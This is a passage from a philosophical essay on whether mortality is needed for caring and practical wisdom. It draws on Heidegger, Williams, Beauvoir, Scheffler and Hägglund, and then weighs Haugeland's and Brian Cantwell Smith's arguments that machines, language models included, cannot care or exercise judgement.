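Heidegger can answer that the condemned man was *expecting* his death, on a known date and in a known form, which is the attitude Heidegger warns against.

Sartre's other point is harder to answer. He thought that people are finite because they have to choose, and that they would be finite even if they never died. Suppose an immortal woman spends her first century as a soldier, though she could have been a musician. She can take up the violin in her second century, but her earlier choice has permanently ruled out a life in which music came first.

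Her choice didn't exclude very much, though. She still gets to play the violin, while a mortal who leaves the army at seventy probably won't get to play it well. Many choices make us give up more because we die, but some would make us give up just as much if we lived forever. For example, a father who spends his daughter's childhood at the office misses it, however long they both live.

### What there is to learn

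Even if Heidegger is right and someone does live in this way, she isn't obviously wiser. Ikeda's *Agency and Mortality* connects Heidegger's account of death with Aristotle's question about happiness, or what it is for a human life to go well. If the connection holds, facing death should improve her judgement about how to live as well as her courage.

The best case for thinking that facing death makes a person wise is that it can bring self-knowledge. Ivan discovers that he had faint impulses to resist what his superiors thought good, that he suppressed them at once, and that they may have been the best thing about him. Grimm counts this kind of self-knowledge as part of wisdom. But a person can learn the same thing from a divorce or a frank friend. And if a doctor had cured Ivan the next morning and somehow made him immortal, he would still have known what he had learned.

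It is less clear that thinking about death improves people's sense of what matters. A woman who asks what she would do with one week left won't go to the dentist, pay into a pension or start a medical degree, though these may be excellent things to do if she has forty years. Kierkegaard and Heidegger avoid this mistake by stressing that nobody knows how long she has, so her plans must make sense for both a short life and a long one. But then thinking about death only gives her a reason not to put off forever what she cares about, and doesn't help her decide what to care about. In Ivan's last hours, the sight of his wife and son in tears changes his mind about how to act.

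Only resolve remains, and a fool can have that. Heidegger asks what a resolute person should resolve on, and replies, "Only the resolution itself can give the answer." He says he isn't proposing any particular ideal of how to live. So a man might face his death squarely and decide for himself to abandon his children and sail round the world.

A defender of Heidegger can reply that resolve, as he describes it, is more than determination. People who simply do what "one" does know only the "general situation", while the resolute person sees what is possible here and now. This is close to the grasp of particulars that Aristotle thought wisdom needs, which counts in Heidegger's favour. But someone with bad aims can also have this grasp, and would then be clever without being wise.

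Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933. Thomson counts this among "the grossest errors of judgment" and takes it as a reason to check Heidegger's descriptions against one's own experience. Heidegger understood the argument about death as well as anyone has, and he still made this error. This doesn't refute his account, since nobody can say whether he lived up to it.

### Reminders of death

Psychologists have studied what people do when they think about their own deaths. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory*, recruited 22 municipal judges in Arizona. Half answered two extra questions, about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused and what would happen to them physically when they died. All the judges then set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in a hypothetical case. Bail averaged $455 among the judges who had written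 about death and $50 among the others.

The researchers were testing the theory that people manage their terror of death by holding more firmly to their culture's values. In a follow-up with students, a reminder of death made people harsher only if they already disapproved of prostitution. In another, it made people recommend a larger reward for someone who had behaved heroically. On this evidence, thinking about death strengthens the values people already have, whether or not those values are good. If the effect on the judges was real, the reminder made their judgement worse, whatever the right bail was, because their own mortality had no bearing on the case.

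The effect may not have been real. Twenty-two judges is a very small sample, and a much larger project later failed to find a related effect. Many Labs 4 (2022), led by the psychologist Richard Klein, repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. The original researchers had found that writing about death made students favour the patriotic writer more. Many Labs 4 tested 1,550 people at 17 laboratories, after exclusions, and did not find this effect, even where the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers.

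Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) replied to an early version of these results in *A Word of Caution about Many Labs 4*. They pointed out that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and said that the effect appeared in the expert-advised version once they excluded those laboratories. But Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, tried many rules for including data and found evidence against the effect under most of them. Nobody in this dispute repeated the experiment on judges, but it is now hard to put much weight on a small study of the same kind, so the $455 is weak evidence that thinking about death damages judgement.

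Kierkegaard would have said that none of these people were in earnest, because they filled in a form about death and went on to the next page, much as Peter Ivanovich went off to play cards. *Greed, Death, and Values* (Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues, 2004) reports experiments closer to what he had in mind, in which people imagined their own deaths in detail and looked back over their lives. Among people who cared a lot about money and status, this exercise made behaviour less greedy, while the usual brief reminder of death made it greedier. Tolstoy would have predicted this. However, these experiments were small and came from the same period as the ones that later proved hard to repeat, and behaving less greedily for a short time is only a small part of wisdom.

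### The dying and the unlucky

People who are really dying might be better witnesses. For *Reflections on Wisdom at the End of Life* (2018), Montross-Thomas, Joseph and colleagues asked 21 hospice patients, aged 58 to 97 and in the last six months of their lives, what wisdom is and how their illness had affected their understanding of it. The patients' general descriptions of wisdom were much like those in earlier research, but many also said their outlook had changed since the diagnosis. They described balancing acceptance of what was happening with a continued desire to grow, which led them both to live each day fully and to plan what they would leave behind.

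These interviews are good evidence of how some dying people see wisdom, but they can't establish that dying made anyone wiser. The researchers had no earlier interviews with the same patients and no comparison group of healthy people the same age, and they didn't test anybody's judgement. People who agree to talk to a researcher about wisdom in their last months may also be unusually reflective to begin with.

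Hardship is easier to study than dying, because researchers can go back to the same people afterwards. *None the wiser* (Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues, 2021) followed 499 adults for a year. In each of four surveys, participants described the worst thing that had recently happened to them and how they had thought about it. They rated themselves on habits of mind such as intellectual humility, as Smith, Dorfman and colleagues explain in *Wisdom Reconsidered*. The average score stayed about the same over the year for most kinds of adversity, but fell after conflicts with other people.

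The exception was people who looked at their conflicts as an outsider might. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022) reports that they kept their level of wisdom, which fits with experiments on how people reason about their own problems. This is a difficulty for the view that having something at stake sharpens judgement, since the people who did best stepped back from their own stake. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's wisdom before the study began, and one of them told PsyPost that growth might take longer than a year. Self-ratings are also a doubtful measure of humility, because someone who has just become humbler may rate herself lower. And most of the participants' troubles were far less serious than facing death.

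Other researchers have found growth by asking people to look back over a longer period. *How people cope with difficult life events fuels development of wisdom*, from Oregon State University, describes a study by Heidi Igarashi and her colleagues of how adults coped with events such as bereavement, divorce, illness or losing a job. Carolyn Aldwin, one of the researchers, said that those who arrived at new meaning were generally the ones who had to work to sort things out. People may exaggerate how much they have grown when they look back years later, so this is weaker evidence of change than a study that follows them through the events. But the two findings are compatible if hardship helps only those who think it through. Long before his illness, Ivan Ilyich's marriage had become unhappy and his superiors had passed him over for promotion. He responded by spending more time at work and finding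 a job with a better salary.

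## Elina Makropulos and Fosca: whether an immortal could go on caring

Ivan Ilyich found out what he cared about when he had almost no time left to act on it. Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, has the opposite problem. Her father, a court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. She is 342, and in the philosopher Bernard Williams's retelling she has been 42 for 300 years. She has been a famous singer under one name after another, but neither singing nor other people mean anything to her anymore. When a young man kills himself for love of her, she hardly reacts. In the end she refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman burns the recipe.

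Elina has lived longer than anyone else in the play but isn't the wisest person in it, so wisdom doesn't come from long experience alone. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams argues that what happened to her would happen to anyone who lived long enough.

### Reasons to go on living

Williams starts by asking what could give a person a reason to stay alive at all. Some desires can't, because they already assume that the person will be alive. A man may want dinner tonight and no toothache tomorrow, but only on the assumption that he will be there. Other desires don't depend on that assumption. For example, a woman may want to stay alive so that she can finish her novel or see her son grow up. Williams called these desires "categorical", and he thought they explain why death is usually bad for the person who dies.

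Williams and Thomas Nagel could agree up to this point, but they draw different conclusions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* explains. Nagel thinks death is always an evil, because more life always makes more good things available. Williams thinks it is a misfortune to die too early but a good thing that people aren't immortal, because in an endless life their categorical desires would run out.

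Williams's argument is a dilemma. If Elina's character stays roughly as it was at forty-two, then sooner or later everything that could happen to a woman like her and mean something to her will have happened. Williams didn't think a more cheerful temperament would have saved her. He compared her boredom to a correct perception of how little her surroundings still have to offer her.

If Elina's character kept changing, she could always find something new to want. But if the person enjoying life in a thousand years shares none of Elina's present aims, it is unclear why Elina should take the elixir for her sake. Williams also considered a life of total absorption in intellectual inquiry, which sounds much like Spinoza's ideal. He answered that if a person really loses herself in inquiry, we can again doubt whether she is the one who goes on living.

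John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams had overlooked how many pleasures people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain just to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again, but she can keep enjoying food, music, sex and prayer, at least if she spaces them out and mixes them with other things. For example, a forty-year-old can still look forward to dinner after eating more than fourteen thousand of them.

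This doesn't quite answer the argument, because dinner is the kind of thing Williams thought people want only if they are going to be alive anyway. Fischer needs pleasures that are worth staying alive for. Music may be one, since a pianist can want to live in order to go on playing.

People also acquire new interests. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, points out that they outgrow their commitments even in a life of ordinary length. A woman of fifty feels bound by the plans she made last year, but hardly at all by the ones she made at ten. We don't conclude from this that the ten-year-old had no reason to want to grow up. If change is acceptable when it is gradual and happens for reasons the person understands at the time, an immortal could perhaps keep changing this way without ever being replaced by someone else.

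Gorman defends a version of Williams's argument but thinks that even at its best it supports a weaker conclusion than Williams's. In Gorman's view, some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This seems about right, given that nobody has lived much past 120.

Only the boredom half of Williams's dilemma, though, threatens the idea of a wise immortal. Williams is asking whether Elina has reason to *want* an endless life. If her character changed completely every few centuries, she might have none, but in each century she could still care a great deal about something and judge well what to do about it.

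### The man who wanted more time

Simone de Beauvoir's novel *All Men Are Mortal* (1946) is about Fosca, a nobleman in medieval Italy who chooses to become immortal for public-spirited reasons. He sees one ruler after another fall before achieving anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone de Beauvoir*, he wants to save the world and believes that only his lack of time prevents it. So he drinks a potion after testing it on a mouse. He rules his town for two centuries, advises the emperor Charles V, explores North America, works as a chemist in Paris and lives through the revolution of 1830. In the 1930s he tells his story to an actress called Régine and describes himself as a dead man.

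Beauvoir said that without death there could be no projects and no values. Berk (2021), in *Beauvoir's Philosophy of Meaning in Life*, finds it "not entirely clear" why she thought so, and takes Fosca's apathy as the best clue. On this reading, nothing moves Fosca because he can't die, so he takes up hardly any projects, and without them his life has no meaning. Beauvoir's claim is more puzzling given *Pyrrhus and Cineas* (1944), where she argued that a project has meaning only while someone is engaged in it, and that a person who finishes one should start another. A life of such projects has no natural end, so an immortal could carry on indefinitely, provided that something still moved him.

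Fosca may be ruined by a fault he shares with many mortal fathers rather than by his immortality. Klaw (1996) argues in *Subverting the Dominant Order* that he keeps trying to live through other people or for them, and won't let them decide anything for themselves. His son Antoine asks what use it was to learn to think if he must follow his father's advice blindly. The explorer Carlier, whom Fosca insists on protecting, says he has to feel alive even if it kills him, and eventually commits suicide. Klaw compares Fosca to a patriarchy that uses its greater experience as an excuse for keeping women and young men out of public affairs.

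Fosca's plan would not have worked even if he had handled people better, because it needed others to commit themselves to his vision, and no amount of time could guarantee that. His descendant Armand, a revolutionary, accepts that later generations may drop his cause and works for what he can achieve now. An immortal could in principle learn this attitude from him.

Fosca's wife Marianne makes a different complaint, which does depend on his being immortal. When she discovers his secret, she tells him that she had given herself to him completely, while "you were only lending yourself to me". Their thirty years of marriage take up much of her life but very little of his. She is right that he gives up less than she does. But it doesn't follow that he loves her less, and he will have to live without her for far longer than any mortal widower.

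The novel is rather mixed evidence for Beauvoir's view. Literariness' *Analysis of Simone de Beauvoir's All Men Are Mortal* (2022) describes Fosca the scientist as coldly examining the world without truly caring about anything. Yet he falls in love with Marianne during this period, and he abandons science after she dies. Carlier's excitement had revived him before that, and Armand's revolution interests him for a while afterwards. Each time, he comes to share the interest of a mortal who badly wants something. This stops working after six hundred years only because Beauvoir decided it would, just as Čapek decided on three hundred for Elina.

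### Two projects and a friend

In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler expresses only qualified sympathy for Williams, but he agrees that people need to die if they are to stay confident that what they do is worth doing. He makes his fuller case in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where he argues that valuing something involves giving it priority over other things. People have to set priorities because they will run out of time before they can do everything. Without that limit, Scheffler thinks, it is doubtful whether they would value things at all. "An eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all," he writes, in a passage that Ferrero quotes. His argument doesn't depend on guessing when an immortal would get bored.

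The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with the political philosopher John Rawls's point that questions of justice arise when goods are moderately scarce, so there is something to share out but not enough for everybody to have all they want. Scheffler says much the same about time and value.

Suppose a woman with ten years to live wants to build a boat and sail it round the coast, and also to write a history of her village. Each project would take six years, so she can finish only one. She has to ask herself which matters more to her, perhaps for the first time.

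If she had endless time, she could finish the boat in year six and the history in year twelve. She would still have to decide which to do first, but if nothing else changed, she could toss a coin. Scheffler makes this point, and he is right as far as it goes.

Now suppose that the woman's oldest friend will die in eight years. The friend is the only person who remembers the village as it used to be, and the woman can't write a good history without her help throughout. The history takes six years, so if the woman writes it first, she can still build the boat afterwards. If she builds the boat first, she will have only two years left with her friend and will lose the history for good, so she can no longer choose the order by tossing a coin.

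Suppose, finally, that the boat is also for the friend, because the two of them have talked about that voyage since they were girls. Both projects now have to fit into eight years. There isn't enough time for both, so the immortal has to give one up for ever, as the mortal did.

A defender of Scheffler might object that the example still relies on somebody else's death. But the deadline could instead come from the friend emigrating or the harbour silting up. Ferrero similarly argues that deliberation requires a scarcity of *opportunities*, which could be scarce even if everyone lived for ever. He admits that he can't prove such a life is conceivable, but thinks he has shifted the burden of proof to people who say it isn't.

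The objection would succeed against a more extreme kind of immortality, in which nobody ever dies or leaves and every missed chance comes round again. Tossing a coin would then be good enough for most decisions. So Scheffler's argument shows that a being who has to set priorities must be able to miss out on things, but not that it must die.

Another part of *Death and the Afterlife* supports the same conclusion. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of them would lose heart. Looking for a cure for cancer, for example, would have little point, whereas researchers now work on one quite happily even if they know they will die before anyone finds it. Berk notes that Beauvoir had similarly observed that the end of the world would rob her projects of meaning in a way her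 own death would not. If Scheffler and Beauvoir are right, much of what people care about lies beyond their own lives, and a fixed lifespan can't fully explain why it matters.

### Caring and the possibility of loss

The Swedish philosopher Martin Hägglund makes a stronger claim in *This Life* (2019), that caring about anything involves believing it can be lost. A couple who care about their marriage look after it because they know it could fail. If they were certain that nothing could damage it, there would be nothing for them to do about it. Hägglund concludes that eternal life, as many religions picture it, isn't desirable, because people who had it could not care about one another. He also argues that somebody who believed her own life would last for ever would never feel any need to do something with her time.

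These are separate claims, and the one about marriage is more convincing. If caring means being moved by how things turn out, they must be able to turn out in more than one way. A father who knew that his daughter would be safe and happy forever might still delight in her, but he couldn't protect her or worry about her. Some people would call his delight caring, but it wouldn't help him decide anything, and practical wisdom is about deciding.

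But for the father to care about his daughter, she must be able to come to harm. It doesn't follow that he must be able to die, or even that he would suffer if she were hurt, unless caring means being open to that kind of suffering. The woman with the boat can't lose her own life, but she can lose her friend, and she still needs to do something with the next eight years. Hägglund's argument therefore supports the view that a caring being needs fragile things to care about. To show that a caring being must also be mortal, he has to rely on his claim about one's own life, and the eight-year deadline is a counterexample to that claim.

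### Limits without death

A short life is only one of the limits on human beings. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence. People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. Their computation is limited because each person has a single brain, and their communication is limited because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another.

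The argument about time includes a precise account of how the length of a life affects whether to try something new or stick with what one knows. New information is more useful to someone who will have more occasions to use it, so people should explore when they are young and settle down later. For example, a man rates his usual restaurant 7 out of 10, and a new one across the road is equally likely to be a 10 or a 2, which averages 6. He should go to the usual place if he will eat out only once more, but try the new one if he will eat out twice. He can then expect 6 from the first meal and 8.5 from the second, because he will return to the new place if it was a 10 and go back to his usual 7 if it was a 2. That makes 14.5 in total, against 14 for eating at the usual place twice.

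By this reasoning, an immortal has more reason to be curious than anyone else, so Elina and Fosca seem more like people who are ill than typical immortals. Williams would reply that the calculation depends on a good dinner always being worth a 10 to an immortal.

Griffiths treats his three limits as distinct, so one can ask what would be left if only the lifespan went. A good deal would. An immortal with one brain and one body couldn't sit with two dying friends in different towns, and she couldn't hand her memories to a copy of herself and send the copy. She would still have to break problems into parts. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube, which a computer with a gigantic table of solutions can solve in at most twenty moves. The fastest people take about fifty, using methods that fit into a short booklet. (He contrasts people with AI systems, which can learn from many lifetimes of data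 and pass the results directly to one another, and which he expects to have a different kind of intelligence.)

However, endless time weakens the other limits. Griffiths says that a shortage of time makes a shortage of computation worse, so unlimited time should make it less severe. A slow thinker who never dies will eventually reach an answer, unless the question stops mattering first. A limited brain therefore makes an immortal choose carefully only if the world also imposes deadlines.

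These limits explain why a person has to put some things before others, but not which things are worth having. Griffiths describes an ideal reasoner who decides how long to think by weighing the value of the action that more thinking would lead to against the resources the thinking would use. The formula takes the value of each outcome as given.

### Knowing what to put first

If wisdom is largely knowing what to put first, a wise being must face choices in which taking one thing means losing another, and it must care which one it loses. Death guarantees such choices because everyone who is going to die has to leave nearly everything undone, including boats and village histories, whether or not a friend is involved. An immortal's deadlines can come only from events in the world, which limit the time for some things but let her put off others forever.

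This creates a difficulty that mortals mostly escape. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock published a puzzle about a bottle of wine that gets better every day for ever. An immortal who owns it always does better by waiting until tomorrow, so she never drinks it. The same could happen with the boat. After the first friend dies, there will be another with only eight years left, and it will be reasonable to put that friend first too. No single postponement is a mistake, but if she always postpones, she will never build the boat. She would need to be able to decide to act now when nothing outside her required it. Mortals need some of this ability too, but they more often have outside pressure to act. So an immortal might need more practical wisdom than mortals do, and would probably find it harder to acquire.

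Neither story establishes that an immortal must eventually stop caring. If she did, she would lose the guide that her judgement depends on, and the loss would show. But mortals can stop caring too, sometimes at thirty and sometimes with very little time left. Elina knew that the young man who loved her had only one short life, and it made no difference to her, though she could have worked out better than anyone else in the play how much he was throwing away.

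## The white rat story: Haugeland's claim that computers don't give a damn

Elina Makropulos has stopped caring about almost everything, but she still understands what people say to her. The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that a being that had never cared about anything couldn't understand what people say. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he argued that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that "computers don't give a damn".

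Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, quotes Haugeland's main example. A friend of his kept a white rat tame enough to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. So, "very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded.

Suppose someone has to translate this into German, which has several words for "sheepish". *Einfältig* would make the woman a simpleton, while *verlegen*, "embarrassed", is about right. Both words fit the sentence grammatically, so Haugeland says the translator has to appreciate that the incident was embarrassing. He argues that a being can feel embarrassment only if it has a sense of itself that is important to it and can be "awkwardly compromised". He concludes that computers would need a sense of self before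 they could speak a natural language.

This argument is about vulnerability, not death. In Book 8 of the *Odyssey*, Hephaestus catches his wife Aphrodite in bed with Ares, traps them in a net and calls the other gods to look, and they roar with laughter. Ares and Aphrodite can't die, but they hurry away as soon as Hephaestus frees them.

### What a reader has to bring

Haugeland discussed three easier problems before he got to the rat. At the time, researchers were trying to get computers to understand English by giving them grammars, dictionaries and long lists of facts. He called each problem a kind of "holism" because a reader has to understand some larger whole to make sense of a part of it.

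Sometimes the whole is a person's beliefs and desires. The Lancaster notes give the example of a man who lies down in the middle of the road. He may be exhausted, he may be protesting against lorries, or he may believe he is a strip of asphalt. Nobody can tell which without knowing what else he believes.

Sometimes understanding a sentence takes common sense. "The box was in the pen" is probably about a playpen, since boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens. But any fact might be relevant. In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss what happens if the sentence before it is "They never found the microfilm." Then the box could be tiny, and the pen could be a fountain pen.

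Sometimes readers have to keep a whole situation in mind to understand a story. Khoja, a comic figure of Turkish folklore, sees the moon at the bottom of a well and lets down a hook to rescue it. The hook snags on a rock, and when it comes loose he falls flat on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The storyteller never mentions that Khoja is wrong, so readers have to work that out from the scene.

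In all these cases, the reader needs to know about other people or things. But in the last kind, which Haugeland called "existential holism", the whole is the reader's own self. He wrote that only "a being that cares about who it is" can care about guilt, folly or self-respect, and that only such a being can read (quoted in Lemelin (2025), *Haugeland's understanding*). *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026) describes "giving a damn" as being involved in a world where some things matter and others are trivial, which is more than affection.

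Haugeland also tells a joke. Ralph asks his new friend Lucifer why someone so brilliant and beautiful got thrown out of heaven. Lucifer suggests a game in which he sits on a rock while Ralph keeps praising him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and asks if they could take turns. Lucifer sighs, "That's all I said." He is passing off a cataclysmic betrayal as a slip anyone might make, and readers recognise the trick because they have tried it themselves.

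In a fable of Aesop's, a snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. The snake then bites his animals and nearly ruins the farm. The farmer brings it sweetmeats and proposes that they call it even. The snake refuses, because he will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. A reader who thought of the son and the tail as debts that cancel out would take the farmer's side. (Nussbaum made a similar complaint about Plato's single scale of goods.)

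Most readers of the fable have never lost a child. So Haugeland has to allow that people can understand losses far worse than any they have suffered, provided they have some smaller loss to start from. This is plausible as an account of how people come to understand loss, but a machine might come to understand it in another way.

### Language models choose the right word

Haugeland's argument implied that no machine would translate such stories properly until it had a self. Lemelin defends Haugeland but accepts that language models now handle all three of the easier problems. One of Haugeland's test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." ChatGPT answered that the coat was wet, explaining that a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a coat in it. Researchers used to measure this ability with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous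 pronouns. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics who had helped run it, now concede that language models have beaten it.

Language models can also infer what people leave unsaid about one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who praises a colleague only for always being on time. Models correctly infer that the speaker may not think much of the colleague. The rat story is, if anything, easier because it mentions the jeans, the campus and the applause, so a model that can recognise faint praise has little trouble with "sheepish".

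The rat story is now a poor test, because Haugeland's explanation has been in print for decades and a model may have learned the answer from it. A fairer test would use new anecdotes and compare stories about shame and guilt with equally tricky stories about raincoats. If a translator needs a self to understand shame and guilt, models should do noticeably worse on those stories.

If a model without a self picks the right word, then picking it doesn't require a self. Haugeland could avoid this conclusion only by saying that the model must have a self, which would mean giving up his claim about computers, and there isn't much reason to say that. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, points out that language models bear only a distant relationship to theories of how people process language. So when a model succeeds, we can't infer that it did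 what a person would have done. Even a human translator who wouldn't be embarrassed to take off his trousers in front of a crowd may still know that most people would be, and write *verlegen*.

But the model learned from text by people who had felt embarrassment themselves. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), a tribute to the philosopher, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that language models get the world "on a silver platter" in this way. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes a similar, older view held by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who were influenced by Heidegger and thought of computers as tools that express the commitments of the people who design and use them. So perhaps the right translation does depend on somebody being open to embarrassment, as generosity depends on somebody being in need, but that person doesn't have to be the translator.

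Haugeland can still say that a model that writes *verlegen* doesn't understand the word. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that models lack experience. They learn from text how people talk about quenching a thirst or sitting down after a long walk, but they have never been thirsty or tired. Haugeland's point is about caring, and experience might not be enough for that. A robot with cameras could connect the word "chair" with chairs and still not care if it made a fool of itself.

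### Being wrong and minding

In his later work, Haugeland gave a deeper reason for connecting understanding with caring. A road sign is about the next town only because people use it that way. He called this kind of meaning "derivative" and asked where meaning comes from originally. He answered that a thought can be about something only if the thing itself can show the thought to be wrong, and that this requires thinkers who take responsibility for getting it right.

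Haugeland's example is science. Suppose a biologist sees something under the microscope that her theory rules out. If she doesn't care, she isn't doing science. Taking responsibility usually means checking the sample and repeating the experiment until theory and observation agree. But sometimes they still disagree after years of work, and she has to face the possibility of giving up the theory, and perhaps the whole way of doing biology in which she made her career.

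Haugeland asks who you are, professionally, if your specialty dies. According to Lemelin, he took Heidegger's "death" to mean this kind of collapse. An immortal biologist could face it, just as the immortal weaver could, so the later argument doesn't require mortality either.

Haugeland also doubted that machines could take responsibility, because they can't refuse. People can tell the difference between what they are told to do and what they ought to do, whereas a computer runs whatever program has the highest priority. In 1979 he had written only that machines lacked personality "at present". By the 2006 interview, he was "quite confident" that computational machines could never take responsibility.

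Haugeland considered the objection that someone who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule. He called this "absurd, and even vile", which is a weak argument. Language models refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. He would presumably say that the refusal really comes from the companies that trained them. But parents and teachers trained the person with a conscience, too. His best reply is that she can decide the people who brought her up were wrong, and accept the consequences of saying so.

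### Reckoning and judgement

Smith, who died in 2025, connected these ideas more closely to wisdom. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk, he distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. "Reckoning" is the calculation at which computers excel. "Judgment" is dispassionate thought about what to do, "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he wrote that judgment is "something like phronesis". Keer (2022) quotes this passage in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* and is unsure how it fits with the more technical parts of the book.

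Smith gives the example of telling a computer to copy a file to your USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to that one. Smith's complaint is that the computer not only fails to notice the swap but also doesn't distinguish between your stick and "whatever is in the slot". A person can be fooled too, but she knows she meant a particular stick, and she will want it back when she finds out.

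The same mistake can be serious. A nurse who gives a drug to "the patient in bed four" may harm someone if two patients have changed beds, so nurses ask for a name and date of birth. A good nurse does this because she cares which person gets the drug. But a machine could follow the same procedure, and the patients would be just as safe. Smith could reply that somebody had to care about the patients to invent the procedure, and that it won't cover every mix-up. He would probably be right about both, but neither point shows that whoever does the checking has to care.

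Smith's judge is dispassionate, so she needn't have anything to gain or lose from her verdict, but she has to care about getting it right. In a passage that Keer quotes, Smith adds a stronger demand, that a being with judgement must be committed to its own existence. It is easier to see why a judge must be committed to the truth than why she must be committed to her own survival, since people sometimes show excellent judgement in giving up their lives.

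In an earlier talk summary, Smith (2017) contrasted ethical deliberation, which requires judgement, with "ethical consequence". So he could accept that a reckoning machine might produce the same good results as a wise person. That would be a large concession, since a woman who asks whether to have an operation mainly wants to know whether she will be better off.

Mitchell thinks Smith's verdict still holds in 2026, and that nobody building AI has begun to deal with what judgement would involve. She herself also says that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. But she counts fluent conversation and gold medals in mathematics competitions as reckoning, which risks making "reckoning" mean whatever machines can do. To avoid this, someone would have to say in advance which tasks take judgement, and accept the result if a machine then did them well.

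### A condition, not an extra ingredient

Lemelin thinks that people who are impressed by the right translation have a mistaken, "additive" view of understanding. On this view, a person understands a story by doing what a language model does and then adding something, such as a sense of self. Since the model already gets the right answers, the addition seems to do nothing. The order of Haugeland's examples, from raincoats to rats, encourages this reading because it makes a self look like the last item on a list.

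Lemelin argues that caring is what makes the other items possible. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who thinks reason changes what it is to perceive, rather than being added on top of animal perception. In the same way, Lemelin says, caring changes what it is to read. A woman who reads about the raincoat has dealt with wet coats in the past and will want dry ones in the future. Her concerns connect that past and future, and without them nothing could show up for her as a coat. On this view, the model produces the same sentences by doing something different from what she does, not by doing part of it.

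Lemelin raises the obvious objection himself. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so why not say that a machine understands if it does everything that understanding does? His answer has to be that understanding is less like flying than like being a Rembrandt. A perfect copy isn't a Rembrandt, because Rembrandt didn't paint it. But we can explain why origins matter for paintings. For understanding, Lemelin's explanation relies on Heidegger's view that things can be there *as* things only for a being that has its own existence to care about. He gives readers who don't already accept this view little reason to do so.

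John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had no patience with this kind of view. In a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he said that anyone who refuses to call a machine intelligent even when it can pass for a person has a "non-empirical criterion" for intelligence, and he found it hard to see how a scientific discussion with such a person could continue. Lemelin could accept that his criterion is non-empirical, because he is making a claim about what understanding is, and no translation could refute that claim.

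But Lemelin also says that the lack of care explains language models' "demonstrated indifference" to what is at stake in their words. He cites a news report about a lawsuit in which a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. If a chatbot's harmful behaviour counts as evidence that it doesn't care, then good behaviour has to count as evidence too. A chatbot that reliably noticed when a teenager was desperate, and got him help, would be evidence against Lemelin's explanation.

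### The path past the cliff

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) uses Heidegger to make a related argument about the mathematics of machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For each situation it estimates a value, which is the expected total reward from then on.

For example, suppose a program has to get past a cliff. The path along the edge has a penalty of 5 points for effort and a one-in-ten chance of a fall, which adds 100. The inland path has a penalty of 12. The expected penalty for the edge path is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, so the program goes inland, as a sensible hiker would. If the programmer lowers the penalty for a fall to 50, the expected penalty for the edge path drops to 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10, and the program takes it. You can't change a hiker's mind by telling her that the penalty for a fall is now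 50. "We fear the cliff because we can die," Shakeri writes, whereas the machine can work out the best path but can't care whether it takes that path.

He finds the same lack of mortality in the formula for value. Such programs usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor, γ, which is a little less than 1:

value = expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Shakeri says engineers include γ to keep the total finite, not to represent death. A program that "dies" starts again, so in effect it has infinitely many lives.

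He is right about the purpose, but the same formula describes a mortal. Suppose a creature doesn't discount the future but has a 1% chance of dying at every step, whatever it does. It has a 99% chance of being alive to collect r₁ and a 0.99² chance of collecting r₂, so its expected total is the one above with γ = 0.99. If the creature and the immortal program both maximise this total, they will make the same choices. So mortality can enter the calculation as a discount factor. If the hiker has something that the program lacks, it must be her fear, and fear, like courage, needs only the risk of serious harm.

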